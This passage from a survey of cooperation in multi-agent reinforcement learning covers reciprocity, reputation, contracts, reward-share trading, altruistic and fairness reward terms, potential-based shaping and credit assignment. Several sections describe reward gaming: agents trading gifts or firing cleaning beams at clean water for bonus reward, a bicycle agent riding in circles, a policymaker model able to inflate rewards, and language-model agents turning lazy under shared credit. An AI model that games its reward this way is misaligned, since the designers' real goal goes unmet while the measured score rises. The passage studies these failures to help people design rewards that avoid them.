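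Like LASE, the Reciprocator measures help relative to what it expected. Once a selfish partner cooperated predictably, its measured help fell to nearly zero and the Reciprocator started to exploit it. The partner then defected more often, which made it less predictable and restored the incentive to reciprocate, and the cycle began again. Reciprocators also need access to the full state of the game and to everyone's rewards.

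Morri and colleagues (2026) trained agents that observe only their own rewards. Each agent estimates its partner's welfare by applying its own value function as if the two had swapped places. It has a cooperative policy, which maximises its own value plus a multiple of this estimate, and a defecting policy, which maximises its own value minus a multiple of it. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how much worse off its partner's actions leave it than a cooperator's would. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, then cooperates again.

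When this switching agent played the same kind of selfish learner that had exploited the unconditional cooperator, the pair's total in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two selfish learners. The total rose from 4 to 7.98 out of 8 in the Stag Hunt, and from 14 to 16.8 out of 20 in the Traveler's Dilemma. Both agents were still learning when they met, so the switching agent needed no practice beforehand.

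Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup. The totals were 14 for two selfish learners, 18 for an unconditional cooperator with a selfish learner, and 16 for a switching agent with a selfish learner. These differences are within the variation between runs, but the order is plausible because the switching agent punished its partner mainly by zapping it, and a zapped agent cannot clean for five rounds.

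Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players because a player can then tell who defected and punish only that player.

### Reciprocity in larger populations

Reciprocity can also bring about its own collapse. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes a cycle in populations where players imitate successful strategies. Tit-for-tat lets more generous strategies spread, followed by unconditional cooperators. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators, and cooperation collapses. The paper also finds that selfish learners can escape this cycle if some of them learn faster than others.

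When partners change, an agent may have no history with its current partner. It can instead use the partner's reputation, which records how that partner treated others. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) simulated 500 selfish learners who met in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each could see its own and its partner's reputation, either good or bad.

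The outcome depended on the rule for assigning reputations. Under a rule that gave a good reputation for cooperating and a bad one for defecting, the population collapsed into defection, probably because agents damaged their own reputations by refusing to help defectors. Under "Stern Judging", an agent gets a good reputation by cooperating with a partner in good standing or by defecting against one in bad standing. This rule led to cooperation once enough agents based their choices on reputation. In the simulation, a central authority is assumed to see every action correctly and assign the reputations. Removing that assumption is a goal for future work.

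### Contracts tied to actions

Agents can also agree on the consequences of free riding before they play. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract, a rule for moving reward between agents depending on the state of the game and their actions. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. The agents can then still choose any action, but the system makes the transfers automatically.

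In the pot game, a contract could charge each player that keeps its unit 0.5 and split the money among the other four. A player would then lose 0.4 by contributing but avoid the 0.5 charge, so all five would contribute. Nobody would pay the charge, and each would end with 3.

A single veto cancels the contract for everyone, so a player that refuses ends with 1. By contrast, a player that stays out of a reward exchange can collect 3.4 from the four who join. The contract keeps this advantage only if the others give up after a veto. If they could sign a new contract among themselves, a player could gain by refusing.

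Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can write varied enough contracts, every equilibrium in which no agent relies on empty threats has the highest possible total reward. However, the proposer takes all the gain. It can demand a payment for signing, and in the pot game it could ask each of the others for almost 2 units. They would still accept because each would end with slightly more than 1, while the proposer would have almost 11. The contract protects contributors from a loss but doesn't guarantee them a fair share. Limiting the payments would make the shares fairer but might reduce the total reward.

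Under the contract in Cleanup, the other agents together give an agent up to 0.2 reward for each piece of waste it removes. At the top rate, removing five pieces earns an agent as much as eating one apple. Under the contract in Harvest, an agent that picks an apple where few other apples remain loses up to 10 reward.

Agents had trouble judging a contract before they knew how everyone would act under it, so the researchers first trained them under random contracts and then let them learn which ones to propose and accept. In groups of two, four and eight, agents trained this way earned more than selfish learners or agents with gifting in every comparison except Harvest with two agents, who had enough space to stay out of each other's way. With the same exception, they did at least as well in Cleanup and Harvest as a single controller trained to run all the agents.

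In the second stage of training, whether a contract took effect depended on only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. The eight-agent results therefore don't fully test whether a whole group would agree to a contract.

A contract needs reliable evidence of who did what and a system that enforces the transfers. Designers also had to write the possible terms for each game by hand, and they have to know what counts as free riding before they can penalize it. The proof assumes a single proposer. With several proposers, an agent may steer the game towards a state where it would get more if it rejected the next offer, and the total reward can fall.

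### Trading shares in one another's rewards

Agents that own part of one another's rewards don't need to define free riding. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, using a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 2. Cooperating becomes the better choice when each player keeps less than 2/3 of its own reward, so an even split is enough.

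The researchers compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| No sharing | To defect |
| A compulsory even split | To cooperate |
| A choice in every round, with an even split only if both agree | To defect |
| Trading shares, with each trade needing both agents' consent | To cooperate |

The last two arrangements both require consent, but at different times. When agents choose in every round, either agent can stop sharing on its own. A traded share stays with its new owner for the rest of the episode unless both agents agree to trade it back, so an agent that wants to defect cannot first recover its own reward. With trades in steps of 10%, the agents ended up keeping about 40% of their own rewards. The agents learned slowly, however, and went through a period of mutual defection first.

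In a two-agent version of Cleanup, each agent chose at the start of an episode how much of its own reward to keep, and the higher of the two choices applied to both. One agent became the cleaner and the other picked apples. One agent started by the river and the other near the apples, which made this division of labor easier to find. The researchers were unsure whether the result was stable.

Share trading doesn't require anyone to judge actions, but something has to measure each agent's reward and divide it among the shareholders. All shares also had the same price, which would be a poor deal for an agent that expects to earn much more than its partner. Kölle and colleagues suggest adding a broker to set prices.

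### Agreements between language models

*CoopEval* recently tested several of these protections by having six language models play four social dilemmas in every possible combination. Without any protection, all the models defected. Contracts and mediation worked best, while cooperation based on repeated play dropped sharply when co-players varied.

A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates its decision, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the pot game, it could contribute for all five players if they all delegate, and otherwise contribute nothing. A player who delegates is then never the only contributor, and one who refuses brings everyone's payoff down to 1, including its own. Mediation doesn't transfer any reward, but players have to give up control of their actions.

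The study also simulated populations in which models with higher payoffs became more common. Cooperation increased under these mechanisms, so exploitative models did not drive out the cooperative ones.

These players at least had fixed rules for making agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) had language models negotiate contracts in a bargaining task, with terms ranging from formal code to ordinary language. Across a range of models, the agents performed poorly when their positions were unequal. That is a concern for games like Cleanup, where the agent in the river has to bargain with agents that already have the apples.

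## When does an altruistic reward stop matching the team's interest?

A badly designed reward can hurt a team even when contracts or reciprocity protect helpful agents from exploitation by their co-players. Agents learn to increase whatever reward they are trained on, so they can collect more of a bonus meant to encourage helping while the team earns less.

### A test for altered rewards

An altered reward matches the team's interest if every change of behaviour that raises it also raises the collective return. Let $U^i$ be the return that agent $i$ learns from and $G$ the collective return, which includes only extrinsic rewards. If agent $i$ switches from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ while the other agents keep theirs, the test is

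$$U^i(\pi')>U^i(\pi)\;\Rightarrow\;G(\pi')>G(\pi)$$

In the pot game, a player's own reward does not match the team's interest, because withdrawing a contribution raises that reward by 0.4 but lowers the collective return by 2. With an altruistic bonus of 0.2 times the others' rewards, contributing raises the player's altered reward by 0.08 and the collective return by 2, so the two rise and fall together.

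If every agent's reward passes the test, any change that benefits one agent also raises the group's total reward, so agents that improve one at a time can't cycle through the same behaviours, though they can still get stuck. In the Stag Hunt where a lone hunter gets −2, an agent that starts hunting while its partner forages lowers the pair's total from 2 to −1, so two agents trained on the total may keep foraging. A reward that never changes also passes, because no behaviour can raise it, but agents learn nothing from it. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, and designers can fail to meet it in several ways.

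### Gifts that add to the total

Under the fixed-budget rule that Lupu and Precup tried in Harvest, each agent could give away 40 reward per episode without losing any of its own reward. Two agents that stand face to face and exchange their budgets each finish with an altered return of 40, although neither has picked an apple. Suppose one of them could have picked 30 apples in that time, and no other agent would have picked them. By waiting for the gifts instead, it raises its altered return by 10 and lowers the collective return by 30.

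The replenishable budget limits the damage because it grows by 1 for every two apples an agent collects. A pair that collects no apples therefore cannot give gifts, and gifts can add at most 50% to what the agents earn from the game.

Extra reward can also distort measured results. Lupu and Precup counted gifts in the average return they reported, so under either budget rule that figure could have risen without agents collecting more apples. Zero-sum gifts cancel out in the average. The effect was probably small by the end of training, when agents gave very little.

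In the pot game, agents using DRIVE exchange reward differences, and their altered rewards add up to 16 when one player free rides and 15 when everyone contributes. The free rider would still gain by contributing, so its incentive is right, but a designer who compared these totals would wrongly prefer the outcome with the free rider.

This matters more when a program chooses the incentives. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to set incentives for a group of learning agents and revise them based on the results after the agents had adapted. In the paper's general definition, the policymaker's payoff is usually the sum of the agents' rewards under the rules it has set. This is harmless if the policymaker can only tax and redistribute, but if it can create reward, it can raise its payoff by giving the agents more reward for the same behaviour.

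### Paying for acts instead of results

Designers often reward helping directly because agents are slow to discover it. For example, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a version of Cleanup that adds a small bonus for cleaning the river, because training took much longer without it.

The effect of such a bonus depends on what triggers it. Suppose each use of the cleaning beam earns 0.1. An agent that fires at clean water on every step of a 1,000-step episode then collects 100, as much as it would get for eating 100 apples, and the team gets nothing. If the agent instead earns 0.1 for each piece of waste it removes, shots at clean water earn nothing. Since new waste appears about every second step, the whole group can then collect only about 50 per episode, plus 0.1 for each piece of waste that was there at the start.

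*Should I tear down this wall?* (2020) gave agents in Cleanup a bonus based on results, the amount of waste they removed. It trained one policy with +1 for each unit removed and another with −1. A group of agents, each following one of these two policies, collected close to the largest possible number of apples.

Rewarding results does not guarantee that the reward matches the team's interest either. An agent that gets +1 for each unit of waste it removes gains as much from removing one unit as from eating an apple. It would leave two ripe apples to remove three pieces of waste, even if the orchard already held more apples than the group could pick. The second policy, which discouraged cleaning, probably helped by keeping some agents in the orchard.

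Learned incentives can also shift from rewarding results to rewarding actions. The harvester that Yang and colleagues trained with LIO at first rewarded its partner mainly for removing waste, but later rewarded shots that missed the waste as well.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a well-known case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a single agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point.

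### Too much weight on others

An altruistic bonus can be too large as well as too small. Suppose an act costs an agent 1 and gives the others 0.6 in total. The team loses 0.4. With a weight of 2 on the others' rewards, however, the agent's altered reward changes by

$$-1+2\times 0.6=+0.2$$

so it learns to perform the act. In general, an act that changes the agent's own reward by $a$ and the others' total by $b$ changes its altered reward by $a+wb$ and the collective return by $a+b$. The two agree for every possible act only when $w$ is 1.

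| Weight $w$ on the sum of the others' rewards | Acts that raise the altered reward but lower the collective return |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Gaining 1 at a cost to others of between 1 and 5 |
| 0.5 | Gaining 1 at a cost to others of between 1 and 2 |
| 1 | None |
| 1.5 | Losing 1 to give others between 0.67 and 1 |
| 2 | Losing 1 to give others between 0.5 and 1 |

Testing a weight only in the pot game can miss both kinds of error. Any weight above 1/6 makes players contribute, and no weight is too high, because with each contribution the contributor loses 0.4 and the others gain 2.4. A designer who tuned the weight there might settle on 0.2. In Harvest, an agent with that weight would eat the last apple in a patch even if the others lost four apples later as a result.

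Excessive altruism can even create a new social dilemma. Suppose each of two agents has an altered reward equal to its own reward plus twice the other's, and each can give up 1 unit of reward to give the other 0.6. Giving raises the giver's altered reward by 0.2 (−1 + 2 × 0.6), whatever the other agent does, but lowers the recipient's by 1.4 (0.6 − 2 × 1). If both give, each ends up with 0.4 less original reward and 1.2 less altered reward than if neither had given, so both would be better off by either measure if both were less generous.

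Learning agents show related problems when altruism is weighted heavily. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues found that extreme altruism made the division of work and rewards very unequal, and McKee and colleagues found that a uniformly altruistic population produced far less than a mixed population with a lower average altruism target.

### Fairness terms that reject a better total

Fairness terms can stop matching the team's interest in games where specialists produce more. Suppose two agents in Cleanup get 4 apples each if they take turns at the river. If one cleans full time and the other harvests, they save the walking time and get 12 in total, but the cleaner gets 2 and the harvester gets 10.

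With a guilt weight of 0.8, the harvester's altered reward is 10 − 0.8 × 8 = 3.6. Taking turns would raise it to 4 but reduce the collective return from 12 to 8. A guilt weight below 0.75 would avoid this, but that limit depends on how much the pair gains from specialising, which designers seldom know before training.

Unequal cleaning can be a sign of free riding or of useful specialisation. Four of the language models that Guo and colleagues tested showed the pattern of free riding, in which total cleaning and returns both fell. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept total cleaning high, with only a slight decline for Claude, and their returns held steady or rose. This is consistent with specialisation. A penalty for unequal cleaning could discourage useful specialisation as well as free riding.

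Wei and colleagues measured how much harm a fairness penalty can do. Their equality score is 0 when one of two agents gets everything and 1 when both get the same.

| Agents learn from | Equality of rewards | Uses of the cleaning beam per step | Collective return per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

According to Wei and colleagues, inequity aversion mainly made the free rider leave some apples for its partner and did not make the group clean more. The results varied widely between runs, so the difference in returns is uncertain. Their utility, which combines altruism with fairness, did better than both on total return and on equality, so a fairness term need not lower the total when the reward also gives agents a reason to increase it.

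Designers sometimes deliberately accept a lower total for the team. In Escape Room, for example, Mohamed and colleagues added a ledger of past earnings that lowered the total but spread the losses among the agents. This counts as a failure only if the designer wanted the largest total.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

Single-agent reinforcement learning has a way to add a bonus without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can express the designer's guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra

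$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much.

Over a whole episode, these bonuses cancel out. Each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the final state has a potential of 0, all that remains is

$$\sum_t\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=-\Phi(s_0)$$

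The starting state $s_0$ is the same whatever the agent does next, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

Klassen illustrates the cancellation with a row of states where each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal at the end gives 100. If a designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back total 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can gain reward by going back and forth forever. If the designer also deducts 3 for every step back, as a potential would require, the same two steps total −2, as they did before the designer's changes.

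Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, this is the only form of added reward guaranteed not to make a worse policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

In Cleanup, a designer could set the potential to 0.1 times the number of clean river squares. With a discount factor of 1, an agent would gain 0.1 for removing a piece of waste, lose 0.1 when new waste appeared, and get nothing for shooting at clean water. The agent would receive the bonus as soon as its cleaning improved the river, long before the first apple grew.

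### The same guarantee with several agents

In a group, one agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so researchers check whether a potential-based bonus preserves Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that it does, however many of the agents receive it. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the bonus changes the return of every policy an agent could choose by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $\Phi(s_0)$ is the potential of the starting state. Any policy that was a best response is therefore still a best response.

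Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved the converse, that for any added reward not based on a potential, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria. These proofs assumed that a state's potential never changes. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) addressed this limitation.

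The guarantee does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in 2011 with a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents get 10 if they then choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones. Matching actions and taking the safe route are both equilibria, but choosing different actions is not, because the first agent could have taken the safe route. They ran each version of the game 100 times:

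| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match actions in 72% of runs |
| Potential that favours matching | To match actions in every run |
| Potential that favours different actions | To take the safe route |
| Bonus for different actions, not based on a potential | To choose different actions |

The potential that favoured different actions added 5 when the agents mismatched, but they lost this and more on the next transition. This discouraged matching actions without making the −10 outcome stable. The last bonus added 30 for reaching the mismatch, which was not deducted later. This outweighed the loss of 10, so the agents learned to make the worst choice in the game.

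### Why a safe bonus cannot remove a dilemma

Preserving the equilibria is a drawback when the only equilibrium is a bad one. In the pot game played once, contributing and keeping both lead from the same starting state to the end of the game. A potential-based bonus adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ in either case, so contributing still earns a player 0.4 less than keeping. The altruistic bonus can remove the dilemma because it adds 2.4$w$ more for contributing than for keeping, and no later term cancels the difference. A designer who wants to remove this dilemma therefore has to give up the guarantee that the equilibria are preserved.

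In repeated games, mutual cooperation may already be an equilibrium, and a potential can then help agents find it. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman tested this in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), with the same payoffs that Tennant and colleagues later used: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Their agents remembered the last round and used a discount factor of 0.9.

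Babes and colleagues checked all 16 fixed strategies that respond only to the last round. Three of them form a stable pair with a copy of themselves, and the one called Pavlov earned by far the most. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same choice last time, and otherwise defects. Two such players earn a discounted total of 30 if they always cooperate. A player that defects once gets 4, then 1 while both defect, and then returns to cooperation, for a total of

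$$4+0.9\times 1+0.81\times 30=29.2$$

Cooperation is therefore already stable, but only by a small margin. With a temptation payoff of 5, defecting once would yield 30.2. Babes and colleagues note that in this case agents would need to remember two rounds.

The researchers used each state's value under Pavlov as its potential. Without random exploration, this value is 30 after the players make the same choice and 28 after they make different ones. They then ran 1,000 pairings of an ordinary learner with one that received a bonus based on this potential. In the run at the 25th percentile, the learner with the bonus averaged 2.25 per round, compared with 1.51 for a learner without it. At the median, the two were almost equal, at 2.79 and 2.78, so the bonus mainly prevented bad runs. Against a partner that always cooperated, the learner with the bonus defected and averaged 3.97, just like the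 one without it. The bonus left the learner as selfish as before and only made it better at finding an equilibrium that benefited both players.

Designers can combine an altruistic bonus with potential-based shaping. The altruistic bonus turns the pot game, or Cleanup, into a new game with different equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko's proof applies to that new game too, so a designer can add a potential based on clean river squares to speed up learning without changing the new game's equilibria. The designer then needs to check only the altruistic bonus against the collective return.

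### Proportional fairness as the team's goal

The test uses the collective return as the team's goal, but in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues object that maximising a sum can require extreme sacrifices from one individual. Their example is a healthy person who would have to give a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses.

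One proposed goal is proportional fairness, which engineers first used to share capacity in telecommunication networks. It means maximising the sum of the logarithms of the agents' rewards, or equivalently their product. A small percentage gain for one agent then makes up for an equal percentage loss for another.

This goal permits some inequality. In the cleaner and harvester example, taking turns gives a product of 4 × 4 = 16 and full specialisation gives 2 × 10 = 20, so proportional fairness favours specialisation. If specialisation instead gave a split of 1 and 11, the total would still be 12, but the product would be 11 and taking turns would be better. If the cleaner got nothing, the product would be zero however many apples the harvester got. A designer with this goal has to replace $G$ in the test with the sum of logarithms. The plain team reward then fails the test, because a move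 from 4 and 4 to 1 and 11 raises the team reward but lowers the sum of logarithms.

To combine this goal with adjustable altruism, Xu and colleagues have each agent maximise

$$U^i=\log R^i+\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\log R^j$$

At $\alpha=0$ an agent considers only its own reward, and at $\alpha=1$ all agents have the same objective. They derive how large $\alpha$ must be for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium in a two-player dilemma. If $R$ is the payoff when both cooperate, $T$ the payoff of a lone defector and $S$ that of the cooperator it exploits, the condition is

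$$\alpha\ge\frac{\log T-\log R}{\log R-\log S}$$

when $T$ is larger than $R$. Otherwise cooperation is already an equilibrium and needs no altruism. The numerator measures the temptation to defect, and the denominator measures the harm to the partner, both in proportional terms.

The condition covers only the case where the partner cooperates. The same calculation for the pot game shows how much this matters:

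| Co-players who contribute | Weight $\alpha$ needed on the others' logarithms |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.27 |

With a plain altruistic bonus, the required weight is 1/6 in every row. With logarithms, starting to contribute requires a higher weight than continuing, because a lone contributor drops from 1 unit to 0.6, a large proportional loss. At a weight of 0.2, everyone contributing and nobody contributing are both equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt.

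Taking logarithms of payoffs removes reward exchange's need for a common unit, because tripling one player's payoffs adds a constant to its logarithm and changes nobody's best choice. But the payoffs must be positive and have a meaningful zero. If we add 1 to each payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, so that $S=1$, $R=4$ and $T=5$, the condition gives a weight of 0.16. Adding 10 instead gives 0.28, although the gains and losses from each choice are the same.

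For games that unfold over time, Xu and colleagues apply the logarithm to each agent's expected return over the whole episode. The learning update then divides any gain for an agent by that agent's expected return. An extra apple for an agent expecting 2 therefore counts five times as much as one for an agent expecting 10.

They tested this objective in Cleanup with seven agents and episodes of 100 steps. When all agents learned from the sum of logarithms ($\alpha=1$), the group collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, spread fairly evenly among the agents. When they learned from the plain sum, the group collected about 40. Only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing, and the equality score was about 0.2.

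The fair agents collected three times as many apples as the agents trained on the sum, so they did better even by the standard of the sum. The agents trained on the sum had failed to learn how to maximise it, which Xu and colleagues attribute to noise in the shared reward. The experiment supports proportional fairness as a training signal, but it does not show that the sum is the wrong goal, and the choice of goal remains a value judgement.

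Further runs with the logarithmic objective support the same conclusion. Of the weights tested, 0.7 gave the most apples and 1 gave the fewest, so agents reached the shared goal more effectively when they gave their own reward extra weight. The harvest was also smaller at 0.2 than at 0.7, because the agents had less reason to coordinate their cleaning. With a second learning algorithm, training was unstable and the best weight was 0.5.

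Xu and colleagues have not proved that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and their main algorithm departs from the theory behind the method it modifies. They also acknowledge that seven agents put little pressure on the apple supply in their version of Cleanup, and suggest testing more agents with slower regrowth, so that there would not be enough apples for everyone.

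## Why can agents paid for the team's result learn badly?

When the goal is to maximise the collective return, rewarding every agent with that return gives each the right incentive, because none can gain at the team's expense. Yet the seven agents that Xu and colleagues trained on the plain sum of their rewards failed to maximise it. Each had to learn by trial and error which of its own actions raised the total while the six others were also changing it. This credit assignment problem gets worse as teams grow.

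### Noise from teammates

In the pot game, one contribution always adds 2 to the group's total. A player that learns from the total can't see this directly, because the total also depends on what everyone else does. Suppose each of the four co-players contributes at random half the time, so that the number of contributors among them has a standard deviation of 1. Since each contribution adds 2, their choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of 2, which is as large as the effect the player is trying to detect.

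With $N$ players, the noise in the total is $\sqrt{N-1}$, while the effect of one contribution stays at 2:

| Players | Effect of contributing on the total | Noise in the total | Rounds of each choice needed | Effect on own reward | Noise in own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2 | 2.0 | 8 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20 | +2 | 4.4 | 38 | −0.85 | 0.33 |
| 100 | +2 | 9.9 | 198 | −0.97 | 0.15 |

The fourth column shows how many rounds each of contributing and keeping a player has to try before the difference between the two averages is twice its typical error. Paying each player an equal share of the total instead of the whole total doesn't help, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.

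A player's own reward becomes a clearer signal as the group grows, but a player who learns from it learns to free ride. In a group of 100, a selfish player can learn this within a few rounds, while a player given the team reward needs hundreds of rounds to learn to contribute.

The noise is worst early in training, when everyone is still exploring. Once each of four co-players contributes 90% of the time, the noise in the total drops from 2 to 1.2.

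### Spurious rewards and lazy agents

An agent can also get a reward for something a teammate did out of its sight. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call such rewards spurious. In the pot game, a player that keeps its unit while all four others contribute sees a team total of 13. If it contributes in the next round while the others keep their units, it sees 7. Keeping looks better by 6, although contributing raised the team's total by 2.

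The same paper describes lazy agents, which learn to do little while a teammate does the work. Its example is a two-player football team in which each player gets the full reward for any goal the team scores. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots lead to fewer goals on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

Sunehag and colleagues tested two-agent teams in grid games such as Fetch, where the team gets 3 points when an agent picks up an object and 5 when it delivers one. Each agent sees only a small part of the grid, so it often doesn't see its teammate's deliveries. Agents that learned independently from the team reward did badly, and so did a single controller that chose both agents' actions.

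The researchers instead proposed value decomposition, which gives each agent a network that estimates a value from that agent's own observations. Training adjusts the networks so that the sum of their estimates predicts the team reward. In Fetch, each agent's estimate came to rise just before its own deliveries, although the system had no information about which agent had earned each reward. Value decomposition did much better than the other two approaches across seven tasks. However, on a Fetch map with a single corridor, one agent still became lazy unless the two shared a network.

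Language models can become lazy too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents that solve maths problems in alternating turns. One agent plans and monitors, the other works through the steps, and every turn gets the same credit for the final answer. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers hid one of its turns from the model and checked how much the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had a large influence. Afterwards, the second agent had much less, and often copied the planner, summarised its words or left its turn blank. Training did not improve the pair's score on a set of 500 problems, which went from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems.

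The training method contributed to the laziness, as did the shared reward. It divided the credit for a solution by its number of turns, so each turn of a correct two-turn solution got twice as much credit as each turn of a correct four-turn solution. Solutions with a lazy agent took fewer turns, so training favoured them. (When both solutions are wrong, the shorter one gets a larger penalty per turn, although Zhang and colleagues say it has an advantage then too.) Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. The researchers then added credit for turns that influenced later ones and a reward for useful restarts, and the score rose to 78.4%.

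Larger teams of language models produce many more messages per result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that if every message gets equal credit, a pivotal message gets no more than a routine one. It also argues that judging a coordinator's decisions requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

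The difference reward is built on that comparison. It is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without this agent's action. If $a$ stands for everyone's actions, $a^{-i}$ for those of everyone except agent $i$, and $c^i$ for a default action such as doing nothing, the reward is

$$D^i=G(a)-G(a^{-i},c^i)$$

If the default in the pot game is to keep the unit, a player that contributes gets exactly 2 and a player that keeps its unit gets 0, whatever the others do. This removes the noise, whether the group has five players or 100, so a player needs only one round of each choice to learn which is better.

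The second term does not depend on what agent $i$ did, so any change of action that raises $D^i$ raises the team's result by the same amount. The team reward also has this property, which *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls being "factored". It treats learnability, meaning how easily an agent can learn to raise its reward, as a separate property. The team reward is factored but has low learnability.

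Tumer and Wolpert tested these rewards on 100 agents in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. Each agent decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set, so that the devices' errors would cancel out. Agents with the team reward had trouble learning. The best results came from a variant that subtracts the average result over all the actions the agent might have taken, instead of the result of one default action. With up to 1,000 devices, only this variant made good use of the wider choice. The version with a fixed default removes all the noise in the pot game, but it did not scale as well here.

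One reason is that the team's result is not always the sum of separate contributions. Suppose two agents cleaning a river are enough to keep an orchard growing. If three agents clean, each has a difference reward of about zero, because the river would stay clean without that agent. If only two clean, each gets credit for nearly the whole harvest. The reward for cleaning therefore still depends on what the other agents are doing.

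The difference reward also requires knowing what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In the pot game, a formula gives the answer. In Cleanup, a designer would have to rerun the game from the same moment with one agent's action replaced, continue long enough to see the effect on the apples, and repeat this for every agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, note that it can also be hard to choose a good default action to substitute.

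Their method, COMA, replaces the reruns with a critic, a network that estimates the team's future reward $Q$. During training, the critic sees the state of the game and everyone's actions. COMA then compares the estimate for what happened with the average over what agent $i$ might have done:

$$A^i=Q(s,a)-\sum_{b}\pi^i(b)\,Q(s,a^{-i},b)$$

Here $s$ is the state and $\pi^i(b)$ is the probability that agent $i$ chooses action $b$. The subtracted average is called a counterfactual baseline. In the pot game, a player that contributes half the time gets +1 for contributing and −1 for keeping, whatever the others do. The agents need the critic only during training. LASE uses a similar comparison to set its gifts, but it estimates the giver's own future reward instead of the team's.

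Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles, where each of three to five units had its own agent and a limited view. All the methods used the same team reward. These are the percentages of battles they won on two of the four maps:

| Learning method | Five flying units | Four ground units of two types |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners, better of two versions | 57 | 27 |
| Central critic, no counterfactual baseline | 76 | 39 |
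| COMA | 82 | 47 |

Much of the independent learners' weakness therefore came from how they learned, not from the reward. The central critic produced most of the improvement, and the counterfactual baseline added a smaller gain.

### Help that nobody sees

COMA and value decomposition both failed in a more recent test, even though it had only two agents. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put the agents on a grid with two locked doors and a single key. Each agent gets a small reward for opening its own door. Once both doors are open, each agent also gets a reward equal to the two small ones combined. For them to earn this shared reward, the agent that uses the key first has to drop it for the other.

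An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, so the game is not a social dilemma. The game is hard because each agent sees only the nine squares around it. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its teammate used it and left it there, so the researchers call the drop a hidden gift.

Malenfant and Richards trained nine kinds of agent, ten times each. All nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. COMA, value decomposition and two of its successors even lost much of the reward for opening their own doors. Malenfant and Richards suggest that noise from the unrewarded agent swamped the shared learning signal. COMA's comparison also depends on a critic that can predict the shared reward, and the critic had little chance to learn to do so because both doors rarely opened.

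Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their own door was open made no difference. Showing each agent its own last action helped only the simplest learners, which used a plain policy-gradient method. With their memory, they could use this information to connect an earlier drop with a later reward. They then succeeded far more often than chance, though their performance varied widely. Every other method still failed, including those based on proximal policy optimization, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

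A correction to the policy update made the simple learners more stable. It accounts for the shared reward's dependence on a partner that is also learning. The most stable version needs access only to the agent's own policy, but it requires knowing which part of the reward is shared. An older method that models the partner's learning directly reached a similar typical success rate but was less stable.

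### Sharing less than everything

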